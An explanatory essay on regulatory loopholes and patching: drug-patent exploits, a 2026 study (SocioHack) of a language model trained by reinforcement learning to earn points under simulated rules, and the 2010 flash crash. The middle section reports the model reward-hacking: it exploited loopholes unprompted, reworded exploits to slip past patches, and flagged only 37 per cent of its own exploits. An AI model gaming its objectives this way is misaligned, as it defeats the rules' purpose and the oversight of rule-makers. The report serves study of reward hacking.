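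Paxil had sales of more than $1 billion a year. The FTC later estimated that established generic competition saves buyers about 77 per cent of their former spending on the brand. At $1 billion a year, 35 extra months without generics would cost buyers about $2.2 billion. That figure is probably too high for Paxil. More than a year of the 65 months remained when the FTC published its study, and the FTC later cited Paxil as a case where a new FDA rule had brought generic competition sooner.

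The exploit was visible to anyone because the Orange Book is public, but there was no good way to stop it. The FDA said it lacked the expertise and staff to check whether a patent belonged in the book, and courts had ruled that the Act gave generic companies no right to sue to have a patent removed. By 2002, courts had decided cases on the late patents for four of the eight drugs and found the patent invalid or not infringed each time, but a brand company could profit from the delay even if it lost the lawsuit.

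In July 2002 the FTC recommended allowing only one stay per generic application, based on patents that the brand company had listed before the application. The Senate had passed a bill with a one-stay limit by early August, the trade newsletter Pink Sheet (2002) reported, but it did not become law. Muris (2003), then chairman of the FTC, told senators that the FDA had proposed rules in October 2002 against some of these abuses and finalised them in June 2003. Congress put the one-stay limit into the Medicare Modernization Act later that year, seven years after the first known use of the loophole.

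This was a good patch because it removed the reward for late patents, so nobody had to work out which ones were genuine. A company can still sue over any of them, but to keep the generic off the market it has to persuade a judge to grant an injunction, as patent owners in other industries do.

The limit did not restrict how many patents a brand company could list before a generic company applied. Before 1998, brand companies sued over three or more patents for one of nine best-selling drugs in the FTC's study. From 1998 on, they did so for five of eight, and those cases took longer to decide.

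### Paying a rival to wait

A brand company could also pay a generic challenger to delay selling its drug. These "pay-for-delay" deals usually settle the companies' patent lawsuit and bar the generic company from selling until a set date. The earliest payment in the FTC's 2002 study dates from March 1993. Nine of the 20 final settlements in the study included payments, which ranged from $1.75 million to $132.5 million.

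The 180-day reward, which Congress had created to get generics onto the market sooner, made these deals more powerful. One payment could keep out every rival, because if the first challenger never began selling, its 180 days never began, and the FDA could not approve later generics unless one of them won in court.

Abbott used both exploits on Hytrin, a drug for high blood pressure and enlarged prostates. It obtained three stays on the tablets and, according to an FTC complaint, paid Geneva about $4.5 million a month to keep its generic version off the market. Abbott had forecast that Geneva's product would cost it more than $185 million in sales over six months, or about $31 million a month. Both companies could profit from the delay at buyers' expense.

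The FTC's investigations became public in early 1999, and the deals stopped. In 2003 a federal appeals court held that such agreements were automatically illegal, and the Medicare Modernization Act required companies to send certain settlements to the government within ten days. But in 2005 another appeals court upheld a deal, and other courts did the same. According to the FTC's *Pay-for-Delay* (2010), companies made no such agreements in fiscal year 2004, 3 in 2005, 14 in each of the next two years, 16 in 2008 and 19 in 2009.

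Judging by the timing, the old exploit returned because judges had undone the patch, not because the one-stay limit had pushed companies from one exploit to the other. The limit was already law in 2004, when there were no deals at all.

To estimate the cost, FTC staff started with $90 billion of annual sales of drugs that generic companies were challenging. They assumed that companies would settle disputes over 15 per cent of those sales each year and that 24 per cent of the settlements would include a payment. Deals with payments had delayed generics by 17 months (1.42 years) more than deals without, and buyers lost 77 per cent of the brand's sales in the meantime:

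$$90 \times 0.15 \times 0.24 \times 0.77 \times 1.42 \approx 3.5 \text{ billion dollars a year.}$$

Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from $0.6 billion to $7.5 billion. The FTC was suing drug companies at the time and wanted Congress to act, but its method was fairly cautious because it counted only the extra delay in deals with payments. *Top Twenty Pay For Delay Drugs* (2013), from the campaign group U.S. PIRG, counted the whole length of an average deal, about five years, and got a cost per patient more than three times as high. Its main example is Provigil, a drug for sleep disorders. The manufacturer, Cephalon, paid four generic companies more than $200 million, and a generic that experts had expected in late 2005 arrived in 2012.

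The form of payment also changed. Brand companies may sell an unbranded version of their own drug during the first challenger's 180 days, which sharply reduces the challenger's revenue. In about a quarter of settlements with first challengers between 2004 and 2008, the brand company promised not to do so, which was valuable to the challenger but involved no transfer of money.

The Supreme Court took up the question in *FTC v. Actavis*, a case about the testosterone gel AndroGel. In June 2013, 20 years after the first known payment, it ruled by five votes to three that a settlement with a payment can violate competition law even if it lets the generic company start selling before the patent expires. But the justices refused to presume such deals illegal, as Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court* (2013) explains, so judges must weigh the benefits and harms of each one.

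The Court had chosen a standard over a rule. A standard can cover promises as well as payments of money, but applying it requires litigating every deal, and the FTC had said in 2010 that it lacked the resources to challenge them all. A bill in Congress would presume a deal illegal if the generic company receives "anything of value", according to PYMNTS's *Senate Judiciary Committee Advances Bipartisan Bills to Address Drug Pricing and Competition*. The bill has cleared a Senate committee but is not law.

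### Changing the product

In a third exploit, "product hopping", a manufacturer moves patients to a slightly different drug before generics arrive. Suppose the patent on a capsule ends in December. In January of that year, the manufacturer launches a tablet with a patent that lasts another ten years, and stops selling the capsule. By December, doctors are prescribing the tablet. Pharmacists can generally substitute a generic only for the equivalent product, so when the generic capsule arrives, hardly anyone has a prescription it can fill.

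Product hopping also weakens the 2003 patch, which allows only one stay per generic application. A generic company that wants to copy the tablet has to file a new application, which can bring a new stay.

The Drug Competition Enhancement Act (S. 1040) would let the FTC act against both "hard" switches, in which a company withdraws the old product, and "soft" switches, in which it steers patients away from the old product while still selling it. PolicySoup's *Drug Competition Enhancement Act* notes that companies could still defend a change on limited grounds such as safety. A Senate committee approved the bill in April 2025, but the full Senate had not passed it by 17 November 2026, when senators were still hearing arguments about it.

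A companion bill, S. 1041, deals with "patent thickets", large groups of overlapping patents on one medicine. It covers biologics (medicines made from living cells) and their near-copies, biosimilars. Both come under a separate approval law, but the tactic of suing over many patents is the same. The Senate passed the bill without opposition on 21 July 2026 and sent it to the House.

S. 1041 would limit a company to 20 patents in a suit against a biosimilar maker, but the limit applies only to patents that the company filed more than four years after approval or that cover manufacturing methods it does not use (Congressional Record, 2026). Patents on methods of treatment are exempt, and a judge can raise the limit for good cause. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, cites research in which biologics with litigated patents had a median of 14 patents, so the limit would not affect most of them.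 Companies could also avoid the limit by filing more of their patents within the four years. *US Senate targets ‘patent thickets,’ but supporters say it isn't enough* (Robertson, 2026) reports that some advocates of reform consider the bill too limited.

| Exploit | First known use | Patch | Years open | Estimated cost to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successive stays | 1996 | One-stay limit, 2003 | 7 | Up to about $2.2 billion for Paxil |
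| Paying rivals to wait | 1993 | *Actavis*, 2013 (partial) | 20 | $3.5 billion a year ($0.6–7.5 billion) |
| Product hopping | 2019 or earlier | None; S. 1040 pending | At least 7 | No reliable total |
| Patent thickets | 2019 or earlier | None; S. 1041 passed by the Senate only | At least 7 | $1.8–7.6 billion a year for each of five drugs |

The 2019 date for product hopping and thickets is when a Senate committee considered a bill against both, and companies must have been using them for some time before that. The cost figure for thickets comes from a study of five drugs cited in the R Street Institute's *Patent Thickets, Product Hops, and Skinny Labels* (2026), so it is weak evidence about the average drug. Reformers took on successive stays first, then payments, then changes to the product. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a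 language model on a simulated version of the law, and it roughly retraced that order.

### The companies' case

Drug companies and their allies deny that all of these practices are loopholes. C4IP (2025), a group that campaigns for strong patents, argues that every industry retires old models and that generic companies are free to copy the old drug once its patent ends. Generic companies do have that legal right, and many new versions are real improvements. But the comparison with other industries fails because a drug company that drops a capsule makes it harder for a rival's capsule to reach patients, whereas a phone company that drops a popular model may lose buyers to its rivals.

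The IP Policy Institute (2026), a research centre at the University of Akron, told senators that the number of patents on a drug is a poor predictor of when generics arrive. The usual time from a drug's launch to its first generic has stayed at 13 to 14 years for decades, even as the number of patents rose. A study of 131 top-selling drugs also found no significant link between the number of patents and how long effective protection lasted.

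This is good evidence that delays for the typical drug have not grown, but weaker evidence about the exploits, which companies save for high-earning drugs. Late listing affected only 8 of the FTC's 104 drugs, too few to move an average by much. Generic companies also challenged patents in more of their applications, up from 2 per cent in the 1980s to about 20 per cent between 1998 and 2000, so the average wait might have fallen without the exploits.

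The companies' best argument for the payments is that settlements save everyone the cost of a trial. The Supreme Court gave this argument some weight in *Actavis*, but the FTC's figures undercut the claim that companies need payments to settle. Of 218 settlements filed between 2004 and 2009, 152 did not combine a payment with a delay in generic entry.

### Why the patches took so long

The difficulty of detecting loopholes explains only part of the delay in closing them. Settlements were private, and the FTC needed subpoenas to learn how common payments were, nine years after the first one in its study. But late listings were public from the start, so the delay in stopping them had other causes.

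Litigation was even slower. Appeals courts reached opposite conclusions about the payments, and eight years passed between the 2005 ruling that revived the deals and *Actavis*. A company that expects years of uncertainty can reasonably sign a profitable deal now and defend it later.

Legislation also depends on who cares enough to lobby. A cost of $3.5 billion a year was about $11 for each of some 310 million Americans, although patients who needed the drugs, and their insurers, lost far more. Few people will write to a senator about $11, while a company with a billion-dollar drug can spend heavily to protect another year of sales. It is hard to tell how much lobbying changed any particular bill, but the bills did get weaker. Citeline's *Patent Thicketing Provision Cut From Bill Passed By US Senate Judiciary Committee* reports that in June 2019 a Senate committee cut the section on patent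 thickets from a bill and let companies justify a switch to a new product. A later version kept the section on patent thickets, but the committee removed the one on product hopping, according to Patients For Affordable Drugs Now's *Senate Bills Take Aim At Drug Industry Tactics That Block Competition* (2025). The Senate passed the rest unanimously in July 2024, but the House did not pass it.

Legislators also disagreed about what they were fixing. Hart's "indeterminacy of aim" fits Hatch-Waxman well, because Congress wanted both new medicines and cheap copies and never settled how much of one it would give up for the other. A second automatic stay was easy to condemn, but it is much harder to write a rule that separates a useful new tablet from one a company launched only to block a generic.

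Even broad agreement has not made the process fast. The FDA needed about eight months to turn its 2002 proposal into a final rule. S. 1041 waited more than a year for a Senate floor vote, then passed without objection (Serebrov, 2026, *US Senate greenlights bill to tame biologic patent thickets*). If the House does not pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again, as they did after 2024.

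## An experiment: a language model trained against rules patched after every round

Congress took seven years to stop drug companies from stacking automatic delays. When Liu and colleagues simulated the same law in 2026, a patch followed every successful exploit, without hearings, lawsuits or lobbyists. Their experiment gives some idea of what happens to the patching cycle when nothing slows the rule-maker and a language model searches for loopholes.

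The researchers, from King's College London, Fudan University and the Alan Turing Institute, started from a known fault in how developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring system grades them, and the training software adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. Models often respond with reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, a model that earns points when its code passes a set of tests may learn to recognise the tests instead of solving the problem.

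Tax codes and loyalty schemes also pay out when people meet measurable conditions. Liu and colleagues therefore asked whether a model being trained to earn as much as possible under such rules would start using their loopholes without being told to look for them.

### Seventy-two rule systems

The researchers built 72 simulated rule systems, called SocioHack. For 32 of them, the historical set, they took real rules whose makers had closed loopholes over the years, removed the patches to reconstruct the earlier version, and used those patches as the answer key. The historical set covers credit-card points, airline tickets, the salary cap in American professional basketball, government procurement, seabed mining and the trading plans that company insiders use to sell their shares.

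The 20 synthetic systems have no real counterpart. The researchers wrote a sample by hand, about a school district that raises its graduation rate by steering weak students out, and used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to generate more like it. Each system contains one or two types of loophole that scholars have described in many institutions. For instance, if an agency rewards staff for the number of cases they handle, they are tempted to split one case into several. Human reviewers then checked that each loophole was findable but not obvious.

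GPT-5.1 created the 20 fictional systems by moving the synthetic ones to invented worlds while keeping their points, constraints and hidden mechanics. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 460*, highlights a hospital recast as a "restoration sanctum" and a local government recast as a regional guild.

### One round of training

The main runs used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its prompt includes the rules, its role, the task, how it gains and loses points, and every patch so far. The prompt leaves out the list of actions the simulator can recognise, the formulas for their effects, and the answer key. It doesn't mention loopholes either, although the growing list of forbidden tricks is a fairly clear hint that they exist.

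Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes six plans in ordinary prose.
2. Google's Gemini 3 Flash plays the institution. It matches each plan to actions on the hidden list, works out their consequences and counts the points.
3. The training software turns the points into rewards and adjusts the model.
4. Gemini writes a patch against every successful exploit, and the patch joins the next prompt.

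A standard run lasts ten rounds, which makes 60 plans for each rule system. The reward for a plan is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the plan breaks a patch or is malformed,} \\ 0.5 + q & \text{if it is valid but does not beat the best score so far,} \\ 1 + q & \text{if it is valid and sets a new best score.} \end{cases}$$

Here $q$ is the plan's rank among the valid plans of its round, on a scale from 0 to 1. The software subtracts the round's average reward from each plan's reward and trains the model towards the plans with a positive result.

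In a hypothetical round, the best score so far is 300 points. One plan breaks a patch and earns nothing, while the other five score 100, 200, 250, 280 and 320 points. If the ranks of those five run evenly from 0 to 1, their rewards are 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 2, and the average reward for all six plans is about 0.92. Training therefore pushes hardest towards the record-breaking plan (1.08 above average) and away from the one that broke a patch (0.92 below average).

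The rewards depend on the order of the scores, not their size. A model that can no longer beat its record still earns rewards for obeying the patches and outscoring the other plans in the round, even if all six score badly. Training therefore keeps pushing the model to find exploits after the profitable ones are gone, when a human tax adviser with fees to cover would have stopped.

### What the model found

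Liu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with three methods that leave the model unchanged, and allowed each the same number of plans. Repeated sampling generates all the plans at once, with no new patches. Repeated prompting uses the full patching loop without the training. Evolutionary search keeps the highest-scoring plans and has the model combine and alter them. In the table, recall is the share of patches in the answer key that match at least one exploit found. Precision is the share of exploits found that match a patch in the answer key.

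| Method | Precision, historical | Recall, historical | Recall, synthetic | Recall, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 90.85% | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| Repeated sampling | 84.34% | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting | 79.32% | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search | 78.73% | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |

The historical percentages fit an answer key of ten patches per system, or 320 in all. On that assumption, the model trained with reinforcement learning recovered 196 patches, and repeated sampling from the untrained model recovered 172. Training helped, but the untrained model could already find most of what the trained one found.

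In the airline system, for example, the traveller earns one point for every dollar saved and 50 for arriving, and the airline can suspend the frequent-flyer accounts of people who break its terms. One of the model's plans used "hidden-city" tickets, among other tricks. A flight from A to C with a change at B sometimes costs less than a flight from A to B, so a traveller going to B buys the longer trip and leaves the airport at B. She takes only hand luggage, because a checked bag would go on to C. Under the plan, she also books seven to sixteen weeks ahead, compares total costs including fuel surcharges, and keeps her frequent-flyer account off these bookings.

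The researchers counted this one plan as matching nine of the ten deleted patches, which seems generous. Any careful traveller compares fuel surcharges, yet Liu and colleagues count the suggestion as exploiting a gap in how the airline audits them. Keeping the frequent-flyer account off the booking is a way to avoid getting caught, which is different from complying with the rules. Broad plans like this also explain much of the recall. Across the historical systems, the first exploit recorded during reinforcement learning matched 44 per cent of the patches on average, and all the later ones together added only 17 percentage points.

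In the drug-patent run, the most striking case, the patches came in roughly the order of the real reforms. The first limited stays, the next restricted payments to rivals, and later ones limited lawsuits and product hopping. But Liu and colleagues call this order only a tendency, and with just two completed reforms, a random order would be right half the time. The model had also probably read about all the reforms. Its patches followed the order in which reformers acted, although companies had begun paying rivals three years before the first known late listing.

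Four other open models, two from the Qwen family and two from Google's Gemma family, recovered between 46 and 52 per cent of the historical patches after the same training, so the behaviour is not limited to one model. The training's contribution is less clear, because the researchers report no repeated-sampling results for these four, and all four scored lower after training than the main model did without it (53.75 per cent).

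The usual safeguards did little. The main model often refused when the researchers told it to hack the system and find a loophole. It almost never refused when the prompt only asked it to earn points, but its plans still exploited the rules. When the researchers asked it to review the exploits it had found, it flagged 37 per cent of them. It did well with exploits that raised an obvious legal or ethical issue, and badly with those that relied on vague procedures or on how several institutions interact.

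The researchers also multiplied the penalties for misconduct by as much as 20, which delayed the first exploit but hardly changed how many patches the model recovered. On three high-stakes systems they changed the training itself. The most effective change, making the model's writing less random, lowered recall from 70 to 57 per cent, which would be 17 patches out of 30 instead of 21. Some of that drop may be luck, since other settings produced between 19 and 24.

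### A hundred rounds of patches

Ten rounds are too few to tell whether patching ever finishes, so Liu and colleagues ran five of the historical systems for 100 rounds, numbered from 0.

| System | Exploits found | Patches added | Round with the best score | Final pass rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% | 70% |
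| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% | 80% |

The model found 219 exploits, and the total was still growing when the runs ended. Many of the later ones were earlier exploits reworded. Liu and colleagues explain that Gemini's patches often targeted the visible way a plan had earned its points and left the underlying mechanism in place. In the drug-patent and credit-card systems, the model adapted its plans to the wording of the patches and kept the exploit.

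Suppose a cardholder buys supermarket gift cards with a credit card, collects the points, and uses the gift cards to pay the credit-card bill. A patch that describes only this exploit might read "no points for gift cards from supermarkets". The next plan uses gift cards from pharmacies, and the one after that uses prepaid debit cards. A patch aimed at the mechanism would exclude anything the cardholder can turn back into money from earning points, which would stop all three plans.

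Liu and colleagues interpret the long runs as evidence that patching never reaches a stable state. They think each patch redirects the search towards subtler exploits, and that exploits and patches keep shaping each other for as long as the model earns rewards. On this reading, the process fails one of the five conditions for a workable patching cycle, because the patches do not hold.

The same runs also support a reading more reassuring to rule-makers. The best airline plan came in round 0, before any training, and the best credit-card plan in round 1. After that the model kept finding exploits, but none yielded more, and many late ones yielded less. In four of the five systems, the pass rate in the final round was zero. The paper does not define a pass, but it presumably means a plan that obeyed every patch and still succeeded. If so, none of the six final plans worked in those four systems,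 and only one did in the airline system, though six plans are a small sample.

Whether the patches limited the damage depends on how quickly the gains from new exploits fell. If the first exploit earns 10,000 points and the next 50 earn 100 each, closing the first removes two-thirds of the total, and the rule-maker has time to fix the rest. That would be a good outcome even if the list of exploits never ended. The basketball and procurement systems fit this pattern less well, because their best scores came only in rounds 36 and 50, after many patches. The points also measure what the player gains, not what anyone else loses. An easy exploit that a million people copy can do more harm than a lucrative one that needs a team of lawyers.

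The reassuring reading seems to fit the evidence on damage better, while the researchers' reading better fits the number of exploits. But the experiment can't establish their claim that patching never settles down, because the hidden actions and formulas stay fixed throughout a run and a patch can only add a restriction. Unlike Congress's attempt to close Son of BOSS in 2000, a patch cannot create an exception for someone to abuse. Most or all of the exploits therefore probably came from old loopholes that Gemini had failed to close, rather than new ones its patches had opened. A drafter who understood the mechanisms might have closed them all.

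The simulated rule-maker also noticed every successful exploit and patched it before the next round, whereas the IRS needed almost four years to get a regulation against Son of BOSS into force. But it could only add rules. No judge in the simulation could decide that a plan obeyed every patch and was still an abuse, so the hundred-round runs don't show how the model would have responded to a standard.

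### Did the model search or remember?

The researchers collected the historical loopholes from public news reports, forums and policy documents. A model trained on much of the internet has probably encountered descriptions of many of them, so it may have recalled loopholes that the paper credits it with discovering.

Liu and colleagues built the synthetic and fictional systems partly to answer this objection. The untrained model's results there are good evidence that it was doing more than remembering, because it cannot have read about loopholes in a fictional setting such as a restoration sanctum. With repeated sampling, it recovered 61 per cent of the patches in the invented worlds, compared with 54 per cent under real rules. But GPT-5.1 had planted these loopholes on instruction, from a list of well-known types, so they were probably easier to spot than the gaps in a real statute.

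Results on the synthetic and fictional systems give less support to the claim that reinforcement learning makes the difference. Evolutionary search narrowly beat reinforcement learning on the synthetic systems, and both evolutionary search and plain repeated sampling beat it by more than seven points on the fictional ones. The fairest comparison is with repeated prompting, which uses the same patching loop without the training. Training added 18 points on the historical systems, 5 on the synthetic and 1 on the fictional. This pattern is consistent with training mainly helping the model draw on what it already knew about real institutions.

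The researchers have another explanation, which is that the weaknesses of a synthetic or fictional system are concentrated around one planted loophole. Once a method finds it, there is little left to find, so persistence helps less than it does in a real regulation with many gaps. This is plausible, and one of their results is hard to explain by memory alone. When they trained the model only on the historical systems and then tested it on the other two sets, its best version beat direct training by more than 15 points on both, scoring 67 per cent or higher, above every other method. Practice on real rules seems to have taught the model something general about loopholes. The margin is probably somewhat inflated, though, because the researchers compared several saved versions of the model and this was the best.

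About 13 per cent of the distinct exploits on the historical systems, and about a third on the other sets, matched no patch in the answer key. These could be new loopholes or bad plans. When the researchers had Gemini rate the plans' feasibility from 1 to 4, the average was 2.8 for the historical systems and 1.9 for the fictional ones. According to ThePrint's *AI has learnt a new trick* (2026), which relays a report in *Science*, the team found some entirely new loopholes but kept them private for safety reasons, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from checking them.

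*AIs Hacking the Law* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a German project whose members used language models to look for loopholes in current German law rather than in a simulation. They report finding a substantial number, none of which had been recorded before, as far as they know. They published only a selection that they consider fairly harmless. If they are right, language models can find real loopholes that are not in any answer key. They add that courts stop most exploits through the way they interpret the law, so an unrecorded loophole may still fail in front of a judge.

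### One model as institution, drafter and judge

Gemini 3 Flash played the institution, wrote the patches and decided which exploits matched the answer key. If it got a rule wrong, the same error could affect the points, the patches and the final results. Liu and colleagues had people check two of these three jobs.

For the matching, two annotators looked at 100 pairs of an exploit and a deleted patch, half of which Gemini had called matches. A third person settled their disagreements. Gemini agreed with the final human answer on 93 pairs. Since guessing would produce agreement on about half, the researchers report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

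$$\kappa = \frac{0.93 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.86.$$

This is high, but Gemini made seven errors. It missed four real matches, including a drug company's use of settlements to delay generics. It also counted three plans as exploits although they did what the patch required, such as removing pre-ticked consent boxes where the patch banned them. But the two annotators agreed with each other on only 83 pairs, so even careful readers often disagree about whether a plan uses the loophole a patch was meant to close.

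The rewards in the simulation depended on how Gemini translated plans into actions. Annotators checked the translations of 64 plans and judged them reasonable in 90 per cent of their individual answers. Gemini had found at least one action from its list in 46 of the plans, and both annotators judged the translation reasonable for only 34 of those, or 74 per cent.

A model in training might also learn to exploit the simulator's biases without finding any real weakness in the rules. To test this, the researchers showed the model 441 pairs of plans, in which one plan had scored points and the other had not, and asked which the scoring system would rate higher. The model was right 54 per cent of the time, close to chance, and tended to choose whichever plan came first. The researchers take this as a sign that it was not exploiting the simulator's biases.

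The test is weaker than it looks, because training can make a model write in a way that scores well without enabling it to explain or predict the score, much as people can speak grammatically without being able to explain the grammar. The result also casts some doubt on the researchers' own account. The model could see the rules and the points available, so if it understood how to exploit them, it should have been fairly good at guessing which of two plans would score higher.

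Nobody checked the patches in the same way, although the conclusion about endless patching depends on them most. If Gemini wrote poor patches, the hundred-round runs mostly measured how quickly one language model can get round another's careless drafting. A test with patches by experienced legislative drafters would help show whether the results came from poor patches or from a limit of patching itself, and it would cost little compared with most legislation.

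Liu and colleagues describe their results as evidence for a mechanism rather than a measurement of economic damage, and they want experts to verify any loophole before anyone acts on it. They acknowledge that they did not test the most advanced commercial models, or agents that can use tools and respond to events. They also left out defences that institutions could use, such as expert review and monitoring after a rule takes effect. In practice, they worry about developers who train models on feedback from real use. A company that rewarded its model for profits under real regulations would be running the same training loop outside a simulation.

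### Reactions and related work

Clark found the high scores "totally unsurprising" because he regards the tasks as ordinary tests of ability with some moral greyness added. He still expects automated systems to flood institutions with exploits of their procedures. Jakob Stenseke, who studies ethical AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was also unsurprised but more worried, and ThePrint quotes him urging policymakers to put countermeasures in place. It is unclear how much the simulation reveals about real institutions, and no independent team seems to have published a replication or a detailed critique as of November 2026.

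Related studies support parts of the result. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, had already used loopholes to study how models handle ambiguous language. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents*, describes a more demanding test, in which Sadler and Sherburn worked with experts to measure whether leading models can find "legal zero-days". In computer security, a zero-day is a flaw the software's makers do not yet know about. A legal flaw qualifies if it is newly discovered, takes effect before any court can act, causes serious harm to society, takes a long time to fix and does not come from the government's own action.

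Few of the SocioHack loopholes would meet that definition, since an airline can rewrite its ticket conditions whenever it likes. But the model that found them was weak by the standards of 2026. Liu told *Science* that his team had chosen it to save money and that stronger models might find more.

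## Financial markets: rules for trading faster than people can react

In Liu and colleagues' simulation, a patch was always ready before the model's next round of attempts. Rule-makers in financial markets have much less time. Computers place and cancel orders in thousandths of a second, and a crisis can be over before anyone knows what caused it. Exchanges and regulators still write patches, but they also cancel trades afterwards and automatically stop trading while prices are moving too fast. Neither remedy has a close equivalent in patent law.

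### The crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones index fell 600 points in five minutes, according to a Justice Department announcement that Mondo Visione reproduced. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reconstructed the "flash crash" in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

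| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A large investor starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 pm | The E-mini falls about 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 pm | High-frequency traders trade 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, as the price drops a further 1.7 per cent |
| 2:45:28 pm | The exchange's software stops E-mini trading for five seconds |
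| 2:45:33 pm | Trading resumes and the E-mini soon begins to recover |
| 2:47:54 pm | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture trade at one cent |
| About 3:00 pm | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The investor wanted protection against a fall in the value of its shares. Its program was set to sell contracts at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers trade very quickly and hold little for long, bought many of the contracts and resold them, often to each other. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster. It finished in 20 minutes, whereas the investor had once taken more than five hours to complete a sale of that size.

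CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, disputed this account, replying that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's volume and less than 9 per cent of the volume while the program ran. Both figures are compatible with the regulators' explanation, because high-frequency traders accounted for much of the volume but their purchases and sales nearly cancelled out. Together they never held more than a few thousand contracts, so other buyers had to absorb the rest of the 75,000.

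The crash in individual shares lasted longer. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in several falling stocks, but brokers' systems sent the orders to other exchanges, where there were even fewer buyers. CME Group notes in its own account of the day that shares in Accenture and two other large companies kept falling while the E-mini was already rising.

The one-cent trades came from a loophole. Exchanges required market makers (firms that promise to keep offering to buy and sell a share) to quote a price at all times, but did not say how close it had to be to the market price. A firm that did not want to trade could comply by offering to buy at one cent. These "stub quotes" did no harm until every better offer had gone. The SEC approved a ban in November 2010, and from December market makers generally had to quote within 8 per cent of the best price for the larger stocks. The fix took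 seven months, which was fast compared with the drug-patent reforms, but the crash had lasted only minutes.

### Which trades to cancel

That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made at least 60 per cent away from the share's 2:40 pm price, which undid more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. They could do this because they had central records and the authority to reverse trades, which victims of theft on a blockchain usually lack.

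Figures that SEC (2010) staff presented later that month show that the cut-off was arbitrary. They cover trades at a loss between 2:40 and 3:00 pm. The losses may be measured from the previous day's close, so they match the cancellation cut-off only roughly.

| Fall in price | Trades | Value of trades |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 4,912,125 | $37.4 billion |
| 10–20% | 63,890 | $522 million |
| 20–50% | 21,554 | $125 million |
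| 50–60% | 1,682 | $8.3 million |
| More than 60% | 14,473 | $8.3 million |

People who sold a $100 share for $39 got it back, while those who sold for $41 did not. The trades that narrowly missed the cutoff for cancellation were worth about as much as all the cancelled trades, because most of the cancelled sales were at pennies a share.

Cancellation can also hurt the people who step in to buy. Suppose a trader buys a $100 share for $35 and resells it for $50. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, she still has to deliver a share she no longer owns. Traders told the investigators that such worries made them less willing to buy during a crash, and many complained that the exchanges' process for choosing the 60 per cent threshold was opaque. In September 2010 the SEC approved thresholds that traders could know in advance, including 30 per cent for an event affecting more than 20 stocks.

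### Spoofing and the Sarao case

The joint report did not mention Navinder Sarao, who had been trading the E-mini that day from his home in west London. American authorities later accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone can accept them.

Suppose a trader wants to buy 100 E-mini contracts cheaply. He places much larger sell orders slightly above the current price. Other traders think many people want to sell, so they lower their prices. He buys, then cancels the sell orders. Each contract is worth $50 per index point, so if the price drops by one point, he saves 100 × $50 = $5,000. He can then use false buy orders to push the price up before he sells.

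Sarao admitted using an automated program and other techniques in this way from at least January 2009 to at least April 2014, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. Congress banned spoofing by name in July 2010, and the ban took effect a year later. Prosecutors charged him in secret on 11 February 2015, more than six years after the conduct began and about three and a half years after the ban took effect. The CFTC's complaint, quoted in Themis Trading's *The UK Flash Crash Spoofer Case Brings More Questions Than Answers* (2015), alleged that he was still manipulating the market that April. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in November 2016.

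It is debatable whether spoofing was a loophole before the ban. The wire-fraud count shows that prosecutors could treat it as fraud, but an explicit ban made it easier to prosecute. Spoofing was harder to prove than to detect. An exchange official had questioned Sarao about his trades within weeks of the crash, and WNYC's *Trader Charged in Connection with Market 'Flash Crash'* reports that he boasted to a broker about his rude reply. But honest traders cancel orders constantly as prices move, so prosecutors need evidence of what a trader intended when placing an order. In Sarao's case, they had emails in which he asked for software that would cancel an order if the market came close to it.

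Sarao's share of the blame for the crash is still in dispute. Prosecutors alleged that on 6 May his false orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of all visible offers to sell the E-mini. The CFTC (2015) also accused him of manipulating the market. According to City A.M.'s *Three surprising takes from the “flash crash” trader Navinder Singh Sarao* (2015), the authorities reconciled this with their earlier report by saying that his orders helped explain why one large sale could do so much damage. But Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin conclude in *The Flash Crash* (2017) that the large sale and the nervous market were enough to cause the crash, and that Sarao's spoofing was highly unlikely to have caused it.

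The timing supports the sceptics, because prosecutors say he cancelled the orders at about 2:40 pm, just before the steepest fall. He also used the same methods for years without another crash of this kind. His orders may still have made the market more fragile, but they were probably not the main cause.

### Stopping trading without knowing the cause

Regulators introduced automatic halts without waiting for agreement about the cause, which is still disputed. The halts respond only to price movements. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, called for "deep breath mechanisms" in May 2010, arguing that a brief pause gives buyers time to return. The recovery after the five-second stop in the E-mini was encouraging evidence, although one case cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery.

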